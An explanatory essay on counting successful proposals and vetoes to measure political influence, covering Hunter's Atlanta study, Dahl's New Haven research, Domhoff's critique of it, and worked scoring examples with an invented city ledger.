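# Counting successful proposals and vetoes to measure influence over decisions

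## Why did political scientists start counting who won?

Counting successful proposals and vetoes is a way to measure how much influence different people have over decisions. A researcher chooses a set of past decisions, uses interviews, documents and newspapers to work out who made each proposal and who opposed it, and then compares how often each person got their way. The political scientist Robert Dahl made the method famous in 1961 with a study of city politics in New Haven, Connecticut. He credited people with a success when their proposal was adopted or when they stopped someone else's.

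In *Who Governs?*, Dahl (1961) used the case of New Haven to ask who actually governs a democracy where nearly every adult may vote but some people have far more money, knowledge, social standing and access to officials than others. Some scholars held that competing parties govern with the consent of the voters, and others that interest groups govern. A more pessimistic theory, which came from Europe, was that a social and economic elite governs behind a democratic front. Dahl admitted that this theory was highly persuasive because it fits so well with these inequalities. Well-known evidence from Atlanta also supported it.

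### Hunter's forty leaders

That evidence came from Floyd Hunter, a researcher with a background in sociology and social work. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), he called Atlanta "Regional City" and gave its leaders invented names. He identified these leaders by asking people who they were. According to *Contentious Urban Redevelopment* (2005), a study of planning disputes in Pittsburgh, Hunter started with four lists of leaders, in business, government, the nonprofit sector and social circles. He then asked a panel of fourteen people who knew the city's affairs well to pick the top ten from each list. The panelists agreed closely, and their choices gave Hunter forty names.

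Researchers call this the reputational method because it ranks people by how much power others believe they have. Hunter also interviewed top leaders among the forty at length. From these interviews he described a closed group, mostly corporate executives, who settled important matters in private and then set up committees of lesser leaders to carry out the policies. He found, for example, that nine business leaders and four government and other professionals had fixed the main outlines of Atlanta's controversial urban renewal programme before they assembled a broader "official committee". Other researchers used his methods in cities across the United States, and most reached similar conclusions. C. Wright Mills made a comparable argument about national politics in *The Power Elite* (1956).

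### Reputation is not exercise

Hunter's critics became known as pluralists because they thought that many groups share power in American cities. Nelson Polsby, who wrote a companion volume to Dahl's book, was perhaps the most persistent of them. He argued that nobody can find out who influenced a particular decision by asking people who they believe is powerful. Business executives with a reputation for running the city may disagree with each other about a given project, or lack the time to study it closely enough to take a side. The panel's agreement does little to meet this objection, because fourteen people who hear the same gossip could settle on the same forty names and all be wrong.

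In a passage quoted by the sociologist G. William Domhoff, Dahl complained that neither Mills nor Hunter had "seriously attempted to examine an array of specific cases". This was a little unfair to Hunter, who did trace the origins of the renewal programme. But he based that account on interviews with leaders already on his list, and such interviews were unlikely to identify an influential person whom the panel had missed.

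The pluralists also objected to a single general ranking. Dahl's research asked, among other things, whether the same people make different kinds of decisions. That question can't be answered from a list of a city's top leaders, because the list combines all kinds of decisions into one ranking. Someone who largely decides what happens in the schools but has no say in anything else might rank low or not appear at all. Pluralists had reason to expect many people like that. As the encyclopedia entry *Community Power Studies* describes their reasoning, everyone cares intensely about only a few matters, and politicians seeking votes have an incentive to respond to whoever cares most about the issue at hand. Having influence in one field would then give a person little influence in another.

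### A test that an elite could fail

Dahl also worried that defenders of the elite theory could protect it from any evidence. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) observed that a great many people believe that "they" run things, whether "they" are the old families, the bankers or the party boss. If a researcher shows that a city's visible leaders do not form a ruling elite, a believer can reply that covert leaders stand behind them. If the covert leaders do not rule either, the believer can propose another group behind those, and so on without end.

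Dahl's remedy was to say beforehand what a ruling elite would have to look like. The claim has to meet three conditions:

- The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
- There is a fair sample of key political decisions in which the group's preferences run against those of any other likely group.
- In those decisions, the group's preferences regularly prevail.

The researcher has to fix the group's membership in advance because otherwise anyone can rescue the theory by adding each winner to the group after the event. The group's wishes have to conflict with those of others because a victory without opponents reveals little about influence. If the bankers, the unions and the mayor all want a new bridge and the city builds it, nobody learns whose wish counted. The group also has to win regularly, since a group that wins once may have been lucky. Suppose a researcher names thirty executives,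 finds twelve decisions where they wanted something that other groups opposed, and sees them get it in four. Those thirty people are not a ruling elite. A believer who wants to blame hidden backers has to name them and repeat the test.

Polsby also emphasized conflict, because he thought direct conflict between people comes closest to an experimental test of their capacity to affect outcomes. Dahl called actual disagreement between two or more groups a necessary, though possibly not sufficient, condition for an issue to count as key.

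He was less strict in the New Haven book, where his "rough test" of a person's influence was how often the person carries an important policy over opposition, vetoes other people's policies, or initiates a policy that nobody opposes. Lukes said in *Power* (1974, reissued in 2005) that the last item contradicts the pluralists' own framework, which treats conflict as crucial. The two tests are compatible if they are used for different purposes, the 1958 conditions to determine whether one group rules and the rough test to gauge how much influence a person has. But if a count includes unopposed proposals, we can't assume that every success in it came from something like Polsby's experiment.

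### What Dahl meant by power

The test was based on an idea of power that Dahl had set out the year before in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl explained this with two examples. In the first, he stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right-hand side of the road. They do, but no sensible person would say that he has power over them. In the second, a policeman stands at an intersection where most traffic goes straight ahead and orders it to turn. The drivers turn, and Dahl was willing to call this power because they would have driven straight on without the order. He then expressed the idea as a difference between two probabilities.

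The pluralists wanted to know who had first raised a proposal as well as who had signed it, partly because the person who announces a decision may not be the one who shaped it. Dahl imagined a company president who announces new policies and gets immediate compliance from the top officials. Investigation then shows that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president beforehand, so an observer who watched only the announcements would credit the wrong person.

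The same article contains Dahl's best argument against general rankings. He could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from staying past the legal limit. Dahl asked whether he or the police had more power and concluded that any answer would be arbitrary unless one treated the two relationships as comparable. He saw no valid way to combine the kind of behaviour, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale, which a ranking of everyone in a city by overall power would need. Comparing people within one field of policy avoids part of the difficulty, because redevelopment decisions are more like each other than like the choice of a school superintendent.

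Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" more or less interchangeably, and in the New Haven book he wrote mostly of influence where Polsby wrote of power. Within the 1957 article, Dahl also shifted between what A *can* get B to do and what A *successfully* gets B to do. Lukes noticed this shift from having power to exercising it. Pluralists concentrated on the exercise of power, partly in reaction to Hunter's interest in reputations.

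### New Haven in the 1950s

New Haven is a port on the Connecticut coast and the home of Yale University, where Dahl taught. It had about 160,000 inhabitants in 1960, according to Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*. The city was clearly unequal. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, most of them companies, made up fewer than one in 1,600 taxpayers and held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. The median family income in 1949 was about $2,700 a year, and more than a fifth of families had less than $1,000. Richard Lee, mayor from 1954 to 1969, hired a team of developers and architects and set out to rebuild the city, with some devastating consequences, according to *Richard Lee's Urban Renewal in New Haven*. Dahl studied decisions about urban redevelopment, public education, and the parties' nominations of candidates for office.

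Redevelopment in New Haven looked surprisingly like redevelopment in Atlanta. The mayor, the development administrator and the director of the redevelopment authority drew up their plan in secret, tried it out on the business community, and only then created citizens' committees to carry out its parts. *Contentious Urban Redevelopment* concludes that on this subject the two methods led to the same finding, that a small group made the important decisions. The findings differed on who was in the group, since New Haven's consisted of elected politicians and their appointees. The larger difference was over whether one group decided everything. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, the most influential people in New Haven differed from one field to the next.

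Dahl's team found no hint of a secret group of wealthy rulers in New Haven, either in several years of investigation or in interviews with fifty prominent citizens who had taken an extensive part in various decisions. Dahl added that scholars who reported covert rule in other cities had uncovered it without great trouble, so any such group in New Haven would have to be exceptionally well hidden. These findings are good evidence against an elite that meets and gives orders, but weaker evidence against a business class that gets what it wants without having to ask, because the fifty would then have had no meetings to report.

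The contrast with Atlanta also does not settle which method is better. Hunter and Dahl used different methods in different cities, so either the method or the city could explain the different results. Their followers argued for at least 25 years.

Edward Banfield studied decisions in Chicago in much the same way during the 1950s. One of his cases was Fort Dearborn, a plan to renew a hundred acres of the city. Business leaders were its main promoters, as Hunter would have expected, but they had to use up much of their personal goodwill to persuade other business leaders who stood to gain little from demolition downtown. Hunter's panel might well have put both groups on one list, but Banfield could see that they wanted different things because he followed the project.

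### The terms of the count

In these studies, an *issue-area* is a field of policy, such as schools or redevelopment, within which a researcher compares decisions. A *participant* is any person, office or organisation that receives a score, in keeping with Dahl's view that groups, roles and governments can hold power as well as individuals.

*Initiation* means putting forward a proposal, and it succeeds if the body in charge adopts the proposal. A *veto* means successfully blocking somebody else's proposal, with or without a legal right to do so like the one an American president has over bills from Congress. In the summer of 1949, for example, community leaders in Pittsburgh's Highland Park neighbourhood fought a plan to put an amphitheatre for light opera there. The city gave in, accepting a gift of land from the neighbourhood and promising to build elsewhere. A count would credit the neighbourhood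 with a veto, even though it had no formal power to refuse the amphitheatre. The parishioners of St. Peter's Church in the city's Lower Hill District would not be credited with one, because they challenged the demolition of their building in 1958 but lost it.

Dahl called the people who successfully initiate or veto proposals "leaders", and found very few of them in any issue-area. Counting their successes was only one of six ways his book measured influence, as Baldwin points out, but his critics gave the other five relatively little attention.

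## How did Dahl score influence in New Haven?

In *Who Governs?*, Dahl scored what he called direct influence, which people have when they successfully initiate or veto policy proposals. Ordinary voters rarely do either, but he thought they had indirect influence because elected leaders constantly ask themselves what voters will accept. He doubted that anyone could measure indirect influence precisely.

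### From a case history to a score

Dahl needed to reduce the history of each decision, which could run to many pages, to a few entries. For redevelopment, he studied the years 1950 to 1958. According to one reader's published notes on *Who Governs?*, he examined who introduced each motion, what happened to it, and who voted on each side. Dahl and his assistants also interviewed participants in the late 1950s. He later gave the transcripts to Domhoff, who used them to argue against him.

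Dahl set out his scoring rules in an appendix. They amount to four steps:

1. Compare participants only within one issue-area.
2. Treat three outcomes as responses of roughly equal strength: a proposal passes over opposition, passes without opposition, or fails.
3. Count each participant's successes and failures.
4. Rank one participant above another if the first has a larger share of everyone's successes, or a higher ratio of successes to attempts.

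Dahl's separation of issue-areas follows from his earlier argument that nobody can say whether he had more power over his students than the police had over parked cars. However, as Peter Morriss pointed out in *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's book, Dahl had conceded that researchers may sometimes consider comparable decisions together, and that what makes decisions comparable depends on the subject of the research.

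The researcher has to draw the boundaries between issue areas, and the scores depend on where they go. Suppose a city adopts its school superintendent's proposal to build a high school on land it has just cleared of old housing. If the researcher files the decision under schools, it adds to the superintendent's lead there. If the researcher files it under redevelopment, where the mayor leads, the superintendent becomes a minor figure in that area and may lose first place in schools.

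The boldest rule is the one that makes the three outcomes equal. Dahl thought of a decision as a response to the people who wanted it, much as the drivers' turning was a response to the policeman at the intersection. A mayor who forces a housing scheme through a hostile board gets one success. A mayor who proposes street lamps that everybody likes also gets one, and so does a shopkeeper who stops a parking ban. Dahl presented this equality as an assumption, and it is hard to see what else he could have done with a record of motions and votes. To give the housing scheme more points than the street lamps, he would have needed to know how much harder it was to pass. (He would also have needed a scale of importance, since some of his decisions were fairly trivial.)

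A participant fails by making a proposal that somebody blocks or by opposing a proposal that passes anyway. Failures and successes both count as attempts. People who neither propose nor oppose anything have no attempts, so their success share is zero and their success ratio is undefined.

The researcher also has to decide whether a participant is a person or an office. New Haven changed mayors between 1950 and 1958, when Lee, a Democrat, won the 1953 election and replaced a Republican. The city had already agreed to establish a redevelopment agency in 1952, and people have disputed who deserves credit for starting redevelopment. A score for "the mayor" combines the successes of both men, while a score for Lee leaves out his predecessor's. The office can't rank below either man by success share, because it is credited with the successes of both. Its success ratio will fall between theirs.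 Both scores are legitimate, but a reader who wants to know how good a politician Lee was needs the score for Lee.

### What counts as a veto?

Dahl counted successful proposals and vetoes, but Morriss complained that Dahl never defined "veto". Morriss took it to mean that a single person or some other minority stops a measure, and he agreed that anyone who can do this is powerful. But he thought the counterpart of successfully initiating a policy should be successfully initiating *opposition* to a policy, and he allowed that Dahl may have meant this.

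The two readings can lead to different scores. Suppose a seven-member school board needs five votes to change its rules. The superintendent proposes a change, and it fails with four members for it and three against. The three are a minority that stopped a majority, so they have a veto on Morriss's reading. Suppose instead that a parent speaks against the change at a public hearing and persuades all seven members to vote no. A researcher looking for a minority that got its way will not find one on the board, and might record a failure for the superintendent without recording a success for anyone. A researcher looking for the person who started the winning opposition will credit the parent.

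The definition of a veto matters most for people without public office. If a veto requires a minority to stop a majority, it will usually belong to those in special positions, such as a mayor whose signature the law requires, a bank whose loan the project needs, or a bloc of voters when a rule requires more than a simple majority. If starting the successful opposition is enough, a neighbourhood group can earn a veto by persuading everyone else. It seems odd to call the group less influential because it persuaded the whole board rather than three members.

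Mayor Lee's redevelopment programme in New Haven had a large advisory body, the Citizens Action Commission. The reader's notes on *Who Governs?* connect two of the redevelopment vetoes with a refusal to join or chair it. Someone who refuses has stopped the mayor from getting what he wanted, but the mayor could invite someone else, so this is a much weaker veto than stopping a clearance project. If both count as vetoes, they receive equal weight.

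Dahl's three outcomes also leave out compromises. Suppose objectors persuade a mayor to clear ten blocks instead of twenty. One researcher might count the mayor's proposal as passed, which gives the mayor a success and the objectors a failure. Another might split the plan into two proposals of ten blocks each, one of which passed and one of which failed, which gives each side one success in two attempts. The rules permit either, so researchers who agree on every fact could still produce different scores.

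The broad definition of a veto doesn't require a formal right to block anything, so it at least treats officials and outsiders alike. A researcher still needs a separate rule for the compromises.

### Who led

Few people scored at all. In Dahl's description, many constituents have no direct influence on decisions in a given field, and most of the rest have very little. Above them are the subleaders, who help the leaders by, for example, keeping in touch with supporters and finding out what they want. Dahl illustrated this with a curve that he did not plot from actual scores, with many constituents at the low end and a few leaders at the high end. He said that the most powerful subleaders merge imperceptibly into the leaders, so the number of "leaders" in a field depends partly on where one draws the line.

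The mayor and his development administrator were the main initiators in redevelopment, and they drew up the plans before showing them to anyone else. In Domhoff's account of the book, downtown businesses could often block proposals that directly affected their economic interests but seldom initiated anything.

This finding is more interesting than a single ranking, but a combined total of successes would hide it by counting a veto the same as an adopted proposal. A business association that stopped two projects would tie with an official who started two, even though only the official changed the city. It is better to report initiations and vetoes in separate columns before adding them up.

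The Citizens Action Commission contributed little to the count for its size. It had 25 members, six committees and about thirty subcommittees, with more than 400 people in all. According to the reader's notes, they mostly provided technical and professional services and rarely opposed the mayor. Most of them therefore hardly score by Dahl's rules, although membership lists would place hundreds of prominent citizens at the centre of redevelopment. The scores are the same whether they rarely opposed the mayor because they had no influence or because he only brought them proposals they would accept.

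Party leaders tended to settle disputes over nominations before the public became involved. A 1955 state law required the parties to hold direct primary elections in some circumstances, which gave challengers a new way to compete for nominations. Registered Democrats in New Haven rose from 16,500 to 22,000 before the 1959 primaries, but fewer than half of them voted, and rivals' attempts to take over the party overwhelmingly failed. A count would record these attempts as defeats for the challengers. According to the same notes, Dahl also compared faction leaders within a party by counting how many of each leader's subleaders turned up at party events. This measured the leader's following, so it could register a strong faction even if it lost.

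For public education, Dahl examined the teachers' unions, the administrators' jobs and how people got those jobs. The leaders and subleaders in education overlapped little with those in redevelopment or nominations. According to the reader's notes, only the mayor and the development administrator consistently initiated proposals across the fields, and the people with effective vetoes were specialists.

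### Few people in more than one field

The lack of overlap was Dahl's main evidence that New Haven had no single ruling group. It is good evidence against a group whose members personally take the lead in everything, but weaker evidence about how much one person can dominate a city.

Suppose that a city has ten leaders in each of three fields. If nobody leads in more than one field, the city has 30 leaders. If the mayor leads in all three and nobody else overlaps, it has 28 leaders, and only one of them, or less than 4%, leads in more than one field. That percentage is almost the same in both cases, even though only the second city clearly has a boss.

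Dahl was aware of this problem. He wrote that one needs to know the patterns of influence as well as its distribution before saying who rules. He therefore asked which social strata the leaders came from, how similar these strata were across fields, whether the leaders agreed, and how they resolved their disagreements. He considered five possible patterns and found that four had existed in New Haven in recent years. He rejected the other, covert rule by the "Economic Notables", his term for the city's leading business people and property owners.

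Before 1953, each field had its own leaders, who mostly left the other fields alone. A coalition of leaders who bargained with each other briefly replaced this arrangement. An "executive-centered" coalition followed, in which Mayor Lee coordinated the leaders of the various fields. The political parties fit none of these patterns because they were rivals who fought each other.

In the extreme form of the executive-centered pattern, only the chief executive has great influence in all the allied coalitions, and the other leaders depend on the executive more than the reverse. The low overlap among leaders in New Haven therefore fits both the early 1950s, when leaders acted independently, and Lee's much more centralised system. Because a count for 1950 to 1958 combines the two periods, splitting the decisions at Lee's arrival would be more revealing, even though it would leave fewer decisions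 on each side.

Dahl explained the prominence of politicians by arguing that New Haven's inequalities had become "dispersed". Before about 1840, one small elite had the money, the education, the social standing and the public offices. By the 1950s, these advantages were spread among different people. Politicians from immigrant families usually had modest social standing, but they were popular enough with voters to win office, which gave them legal authority and city jobs to hand out. This made politicians an independent force, whereas most theories of democracy had regarded them as agents of the voters, the parties, the interest groups or the rich.

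### Whose successes were they?

To count a social class's successful proposals and vetoes, a researcher has to decide who belongs to the class, and Dahl made two lists. His Social Notables were 231 families that attended a debutante ball at the New Haven Lawn Club in 1951, 1958 or 1959. His 238 Economic Notables included the heads of corporations with the most valuable property, other large property owners, people who sat on the boards of several sizeable firms, and all the directors of the city's banks. Only 24 people, about a tenth of the Economic Notables, were on both lists. Dahl concluded that the business leaders and the social elite were largely different people.

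Domhoff redid Dahl's analysis with other definitions and got a very different result. He defined the upper class by membership in any of three social clubs, which gave him roughly 1,350 families. For business, he traced which large firms and law firms shared directors. Of the 319 directors and law partners in this network, 56% belonged to at least one of the clubs. Among the 91 New Haven residents who sat on two or more boards, 80% did.

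Some of this difference is unsurprising because Domhoff's upper class had almost six times as many families as Dahl's and was bound to include more directors. But his definition seems better, because club membership doesn't depend on whether a family has a daughter of the right age, as attendance at a ball partly does. The dispute doesn't change the individual successes and failures in Dahl's count, but it does affect what one can conclude from them. A veto by a bank director who belongs to the Lawn Club, for example, might be a success for business, for the upper class, or for both.

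Dahl wrote that the Notables, like the black residents of Dixwell Avenue or the city's teachers, sometimes get their way and sometimes do not. The critic C. T. Burtenshaw, whom Morriss quotes, replied that none of the decision-makers between 1950 and 1957 appears to have been black. The two statements could both be true, but if black residents did get their way in those years, their successes must have been credited to other people.

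### An example ledger

An invented city shows how the scoring rules work. Over a few years, a mayor, a business association and a teachers' union take part in eight decisions. Each participant who proposes or opposes something gets a success or a failure in the ledger.

| Decision | What happened | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clearance scheme | The mayor's proposal passes over the association's opposition | Mayor | Association |
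| 2. Library budget | The mayor's proposal passes unopposed | Mayor | None |
| 3. Eye tests | The mayor's proposal passes unopposed | Mayor | None |
| 4. Tax | The association blocks the mayor's proposal | Association | Mayor |
| 5. Pay scale | The union blocks the mayor's proposal | Union | Mayor |
| 6. Garage | The association's proposal passes unopposed | Association | None |
| 7. Promotion rule | The mayor blocks the union's proposal | Mayor | Union |
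| 8. Charter reform | The union blocks the mayor's proposal | Union | Mayor |

There are eight successes in total. The mayor succeeded in four of seven attempts, with three initiations and one veto. The association and the union each succeeded in two of three attempts.

| Participant | Successes | Attempts | Success share | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 4 | 7 | 50% | 57% |
| Business association | 2 | 3 | 25% | 67% |
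| Teachers' union | 2 | 3 | 25% | 67% |

The mayor ranks first by success share, with twice the score of anyone else, but last by success ratio. Dahl's rule ranks one participant above another if *either* measure is higher, so if we take it literally, the mayor and the union are each more influential than the other.

One solution is to rank two participants only when both measures put the same one ahead, or when one of the measures is tied. The mayor and the union would then be unranked relative to each other. Another is to use only one measure, which the researcher should choose before counting, for the same reason that Dahl wanted researchers to name a supposed elite in advance. Otherwise researchers could pick whichever measure supports what they already believe, using success share if they think the mayor runs the city and success ratio if they think the opposite.

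The choice should depend on what the researcher wants to know. Success share suits the question "Who governs?" better, because it shows how much of what the city decided went each participant's way. But it favours anyone whose job requires many proposals. A mayor has to submit a budget every year, and each one that passes adds to the mayor's successes, even if the mayor isn't especially good at getting things through.

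Success ratio shows how often people got their way when they tried. It favours people who are selective about when they try. The union, for example, could have a perfect record by staying out of every dispute it expected to lose. The measure is also misleading when someone has made very few attempts. Suppose a parent asks for a crossing guard outside a school and gets one without opposition. With one success in one attempt, the parent has the highest success ratio in the city, 100%. The parent's success share is one in nine, or 11%, which seems a much more accurate measure of the parent's influence.

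Success ratios also depend on how much conflict there is. Each of the eight decisions counts as a success for someone, and the five contested ones also count as a failure for someone, so the three participants together succeeded in 8 of 13 attempts, or 62%. If every decision had had one opponent, they would have succeeded in half of their attempts (8 of 16). If nobody had opposed anything, everyone who made a proposal would have had a ratio of 100%. This is a good reason not to compare a mayor's ratio in a field with little conflict to a superintendent's in a field with a lot. Lee's advisory commission rarely opposed him, so we should expect him to have a high ratio in redevelopment whatever his skill.

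The combined table also breaks Dahl's rule about staying within one issue-area. If the library budget is for school libraries, four of the decisions are about schools (the libraries, eye tests, pay scale and promotion rule). On these, the mayor succeeded in three of four attempts and the union in one of two, so the mayor is ahead on both measures. The clearance scheme and the garage belong to redevelopment, where the mayor made one attempt and succeeded, while the association succeeded in one of two. They tie on success share, but the mayor has the higher ratio.

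The mayor lost on the tax and the charter reform, which are about how the city raises money and runs itself, and these losses lower the mayor's success ratio to last place in the combined table. When the fields are counted separately, the mayor is ahead in the schools, at least level in redevelopment, and unsuccessful in general government. This description is more useful than either combined ranking and supports Dahl's decision to keep the fields separate. However, the result for redevelopment now depends on two decisions.

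Even with the full ledger, one decision can change the ranking. If the mayor had won the fight over the pay scale, the mayor would have five successes in seven attempts, or 71%, and the union would have one in three. The mayor would then move from last place to first by success ratio, on a decision that might have been decided by a single vote.

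## Who gets the credit when several people shaped a decision?

The ledger of eight decisions gives each success to one participant. The mayor gets one for the library budget because the mayor proposed it, but a librarian may have had the idea, a budget clerk may have written it, and a council member may have found the last two votes. Initiation combines at least five jobs:

- having the idea
- drafting a proposal that someone can adopt
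- sponsoring it in public
- assembling the votes, money and allies it needs
- giving final consent

Sometimes one person does all five, but in a city government different people usually do them. The drafter may be an aide, a consultant or, now, an AI system.

In Dahl's example of the company president, the head of sales had the ideas, while the president sponsored them and gave consent. Dahl used it to argue that influence takes time, because an influential person has to act before others respond. He thought that a full record of when each Soviet leader took a position would reveal a great deal about who was running the country. But dates only show who spoke first. The president may also have rejected many suggestions. If the head of sales sent up forty ideas and the president picked four, the president had a lot of influence over what the company did, which a researcher would miss by tracing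 only the four adopted policies back to their source.

Sponsors can also get too much credit. In *Power in New Haven*, Morriss cites Sidney Silverman, a British MP whose bill to abolish hanging was heading for failure until the government rearranged parliamentary business to ensure it passed. Under Dahl's rules, Silverman successfully initiated the bill, but Morriss objected that the MP lacked the power to get it through on his own. Almost nobody meets that standard, since even a government needs votes in Parliament. But the government clearly deserves some of the credit, and counting only sponsors gives it none.

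Dahl's formula for power does not divide the credit either. He measured A's power over a response as the probability of the response if A acts, minus its probability if A does not. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the president appeals for them on television, and a 0.1 chance otherwise, the president's power is 0.3. Suppose a bill has a 0.8 chance of passing if an MP sponsors it and the government finds time for it, but no chance otherwise. The MP and the government each have a power of 0.8 when the other cooperates. Both figures are sensible, but they add up to 1.6, so they can't be shares of the credit for one bill.

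### Who started redevelopment in New Haven?

Dahl gave most of the credit for redevelopment to Mayor Lee and his aides. In a passage that Domhoff quotes, Dahl wrote that the business leaders could not agree on a programme or put one through, even under a Republican mayor who wanted their support. Lee then had to "wheedle, cajole, recruit, organize, plan, negotiate" and more to win over the business leaders, the developers, the federal authorities and the voters. Dahl knew of planners' proposals from before Lee's time, but he thought they had failed because they were expensive, the city had no political process for agreeing on a plan, and officials saw little to gain from pushing one.

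Domhoff found in the files of the Chamber of Commerce and the city's planning and redevelopment bodies that much of the plan was older than Lee's administration. In 1941 the City Plan Commission, whose chairman was a telephone company executive, hired Maurice Rotival, a city planner who taught at Yale. Rotival's 1943 report proposed institutional buildings for the area around Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood between the Yale campus and the medical school. A year later the architect Douglas Orr, whose clients included Yale, the hospital and the telephone company, recommended replacing the housing there with highways, downtown business, professional offices and homes for people from the hospital and university. According to Domhoff, the city's first renewal project followed Orr's recommendations exactly.

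The business leaders were also keen to begin. A week after Lee won the election in November 1953, the Chamber's leaders decided to ask him for a meeting to explain the programme and urge him to act. Over lunch on November 19, they promised him their full cooperation and said they would do anything they could to get "a steam shovel starting work". Lee probably needed little explanation, because he had worked for the Chamber from 1939 to 1942 and later ran Yale's press office. One Chamber leader told Dahl that after the city approved the plan, "Mayor Lee took the ball and has been throwing it ever since."

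These minutes are better evidence of what business leaders wanted in 1953 than Dahl's interviews, because they were written at the time, while Dahl's interviewees were recalling events from several years earlier. His main informants were Lee, who hoped to run for higher office, and Edward Logue, who directed redevelopment for him, so both had reason to say that the program began with them. The minutes refute the idea that Lee had to talk the Chamber into redevelopment, but they don't show that the Chamber could have got it without him. Domhoff acknowledges that such evidence "does not prove that the chamber caused the program to happen".

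The city's Redevelopment Agency, which dates from 1950, has at least two origin stories. Lee told Dahl that the "father of redevelopment" was the political scientist Henry Wells, who explained the new federal law to Lee. Lee said he, Wells and an alderman then drafted the local act in Lee's office at Yale. According to Domhoff, Wells had learned about the law from the city planner, Norris Andrews. The Chamber's newsletter reported that the aldermen had acted shortly after receiving a letter from the Chamber. The stories are compatible, since Wells and Lee could have drafted the act while the Chamber assembled support for it. But a researcher who has to name one initiator would credit either the Democrats or business, depending on whom they interviewed.

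The largest project, on Church Street in the centre of the city, raises the same problem. Dahl credited Logue with the boundaries, which Logue drew on a map after months of discussion. But Logue told Dahl about a meeting with six people from the First New Haven National Bank, who said they would support the project only if the city did it "right" and did not widen Orange Street. Harold Grabino, a lawyer on Logue's staff, told one of Dahl's assistants that the first plan had been modest and that the bank had asked for something much bigger.

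Domhoff takes this as evidence that Logue was following the bank's orders, and he calls Dahl's account of the map probably the most inaccurate interpretation in the book. The bank surely deserves credit for the size of the project and for keeping Orange Street narrow. But asking for a bigger plan is much easier than drawing one that the federal government will pay for, so Logue deserves credit too. Grabino added that nothing in town happened without the bank's approval. He worked for the mayor's side and had no obvious reason to flatter the bank, but his remark was still an opinion about who had power, much like the opinions Hunter collected. Dahl's assistant wrote that it sounded like a quotation from Hunter.

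New evidence can also change which vetoes are counted. Lee said he had struggled to find a chairman for the Citizens Action Commission, which Dahl took as a sign that business was reluctant. According to Logue, three people refused: a banker who had recently had a heart attack, an industrialist who supported the project but thought himself far too old, and an ageing industrialist who found the job too political. Meanwhile, the Chamber was eager to start its own commission, and Lee's advisers were trying to keep the Chamber from taking over. On Domhoff's evidence, a researcher could drop the vetoes by business and record one against business instead.

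### Would it have happened without Lee?

Federal rules required a private buyer for the land before the city could apply for money. Yale's president told Dahl that the Oak Street project would have died if Yale hadn't offered to bid. The city also had help from Prescott Bush, a Republican senator and Yale trustee who sat on the committee that oversaw the federal programme. The Church Street project stretched the rules because it wasn't really slum clearance, and one of Lee's officials told Dahl that they had to put pressure on Bush to get it approved. Dahl said in the same interview that he didn't understand why Bush had been so helpful.

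By 1972, New Haven had received $1,018 in renewal grants per resident, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston. Dahl attributed New Haven's success with the federal government to the skill of Lee and his aides, while Domhoff credits Yale and Bush. Domhoff points out that the rest of Connecticut received $132 per resident, more than Massachusetts or New York. This suggests that something helped the whole state, and Bush is a plausible candidate. Statewide help can't explain why New Haven did so much better than the rest of Connecticut, but Bush's connection to Yale might. The figures also include about nine years after Bush left the committee, so they are a rough guide to his influence.

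We can't learn much from the timing either. Redevelopment took off after Lee became mayor in 1954, but Congress made the federal programme more attractive that same year, and according to Domhoff no city had got a federally funded project past the planning stage before then. New Haven also needed the courts to rule that redevelopment was constitutional and the state to pay for a connecting highway. The state first agreed to build the highway in November 1953, before Lee took office, though Lee and Logue then fought for a longer one. Since so much changed at once, we can't tell from New Haven's history how much Lee's Republican predecessor would have achieved with another term.

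Dahl replied to Domhoff in 1979. In Domhoff's telling, Dahl drew on a draft by Polsby and accused Domhoff of leaving Jews and Italians out of the city's elite. Domhoff answered that the city's social clubs had excluded them. They were arguing about who belonged to the elite, so the exchange doesn't help divide the credit for redevelopment. According to Domhoff, Douglas Rae, a later Yale political scientist, deplored what redevelopment did to poor residents but thought Dahl had correctly analysed how it happened.

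A third view is that neither side could have done it alone. *Through A Glass Darkly* (Stone and Whelan, 2009) describes alliances between downtown business and city hall that formed in many American cities after the Second World War, including Chicago, Boston and Pittsburgh. Business leaders worried about the city centre, and politicians about the city's economy. Lee boasted that his own alliance had "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven" because its members controlled wealth, ran industries and headed unions. This third view seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, because the business leaders had a plan and money but needed a politician who could deal with voters and officials. It also means that several participants share the credit for a single success.

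### Rules for dividing one success

Suppose that in the example ledger the teachers' union drafted the library budget and the eye tests, decisions 2 and 3, which the mayor then proposed. Nothing else changes. The totals depend on who gets the credit for those two decisions:

| Rule | Mayor | Business association | Teachers' union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the sponsor | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All to the drafter | 2 | 2 | 4 |
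| Equal shares | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The mayor and the union swap ranks in the count of successes, even though everyone agrees on what happened. The researcher has to divide attempts the same way as successes, because otherwise the union would have four successes in three attempts. If attempts also go to the drafter, the mayor's success ratio falls from 57% to 40%, and the union's rises from 67% to 80%.

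Giving all the credit to the sponsor is a good way to find out whose public agenda the city adopts. It assumes that sponsors choose their proposals and could have dropped them. Voters make roughly the same assumption when they hold a mayor responsible for a budget that the mayor did not write. The rule is also easy to apply, because minutes usually record who moved a proposal. But people who want something controversial can hide behind a willing sponsor, and the count will then miss them.

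Giving all the credit to the originator makes more sense if the question is where a city's policies come from. This assumes that nobody else would have come up with the idea. The originator may also be different from the drafter. If a parent suggested the eye tests to the union, the parent would get credit for the success and the union would get none.

It is hard to know how far back to look for an originator. Orr's proposals for Oak Street followed Rotival's, and the planning studies of the early 1940s all began from much the same analysis as a 1937 book by Arnold Dana, a retired business reporter. Dana had a good grasp of New Haven's problems, but it would be odd to credit him with a success for a project that began almost twenty years later. The search also favours organisations that keep records. A historian can show from the Chamber of Commerce's minutes and newsletters that it wanted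 redevelopment in 1950, but could not do the same for a group of tenants who had only talked about the idea over dinner.

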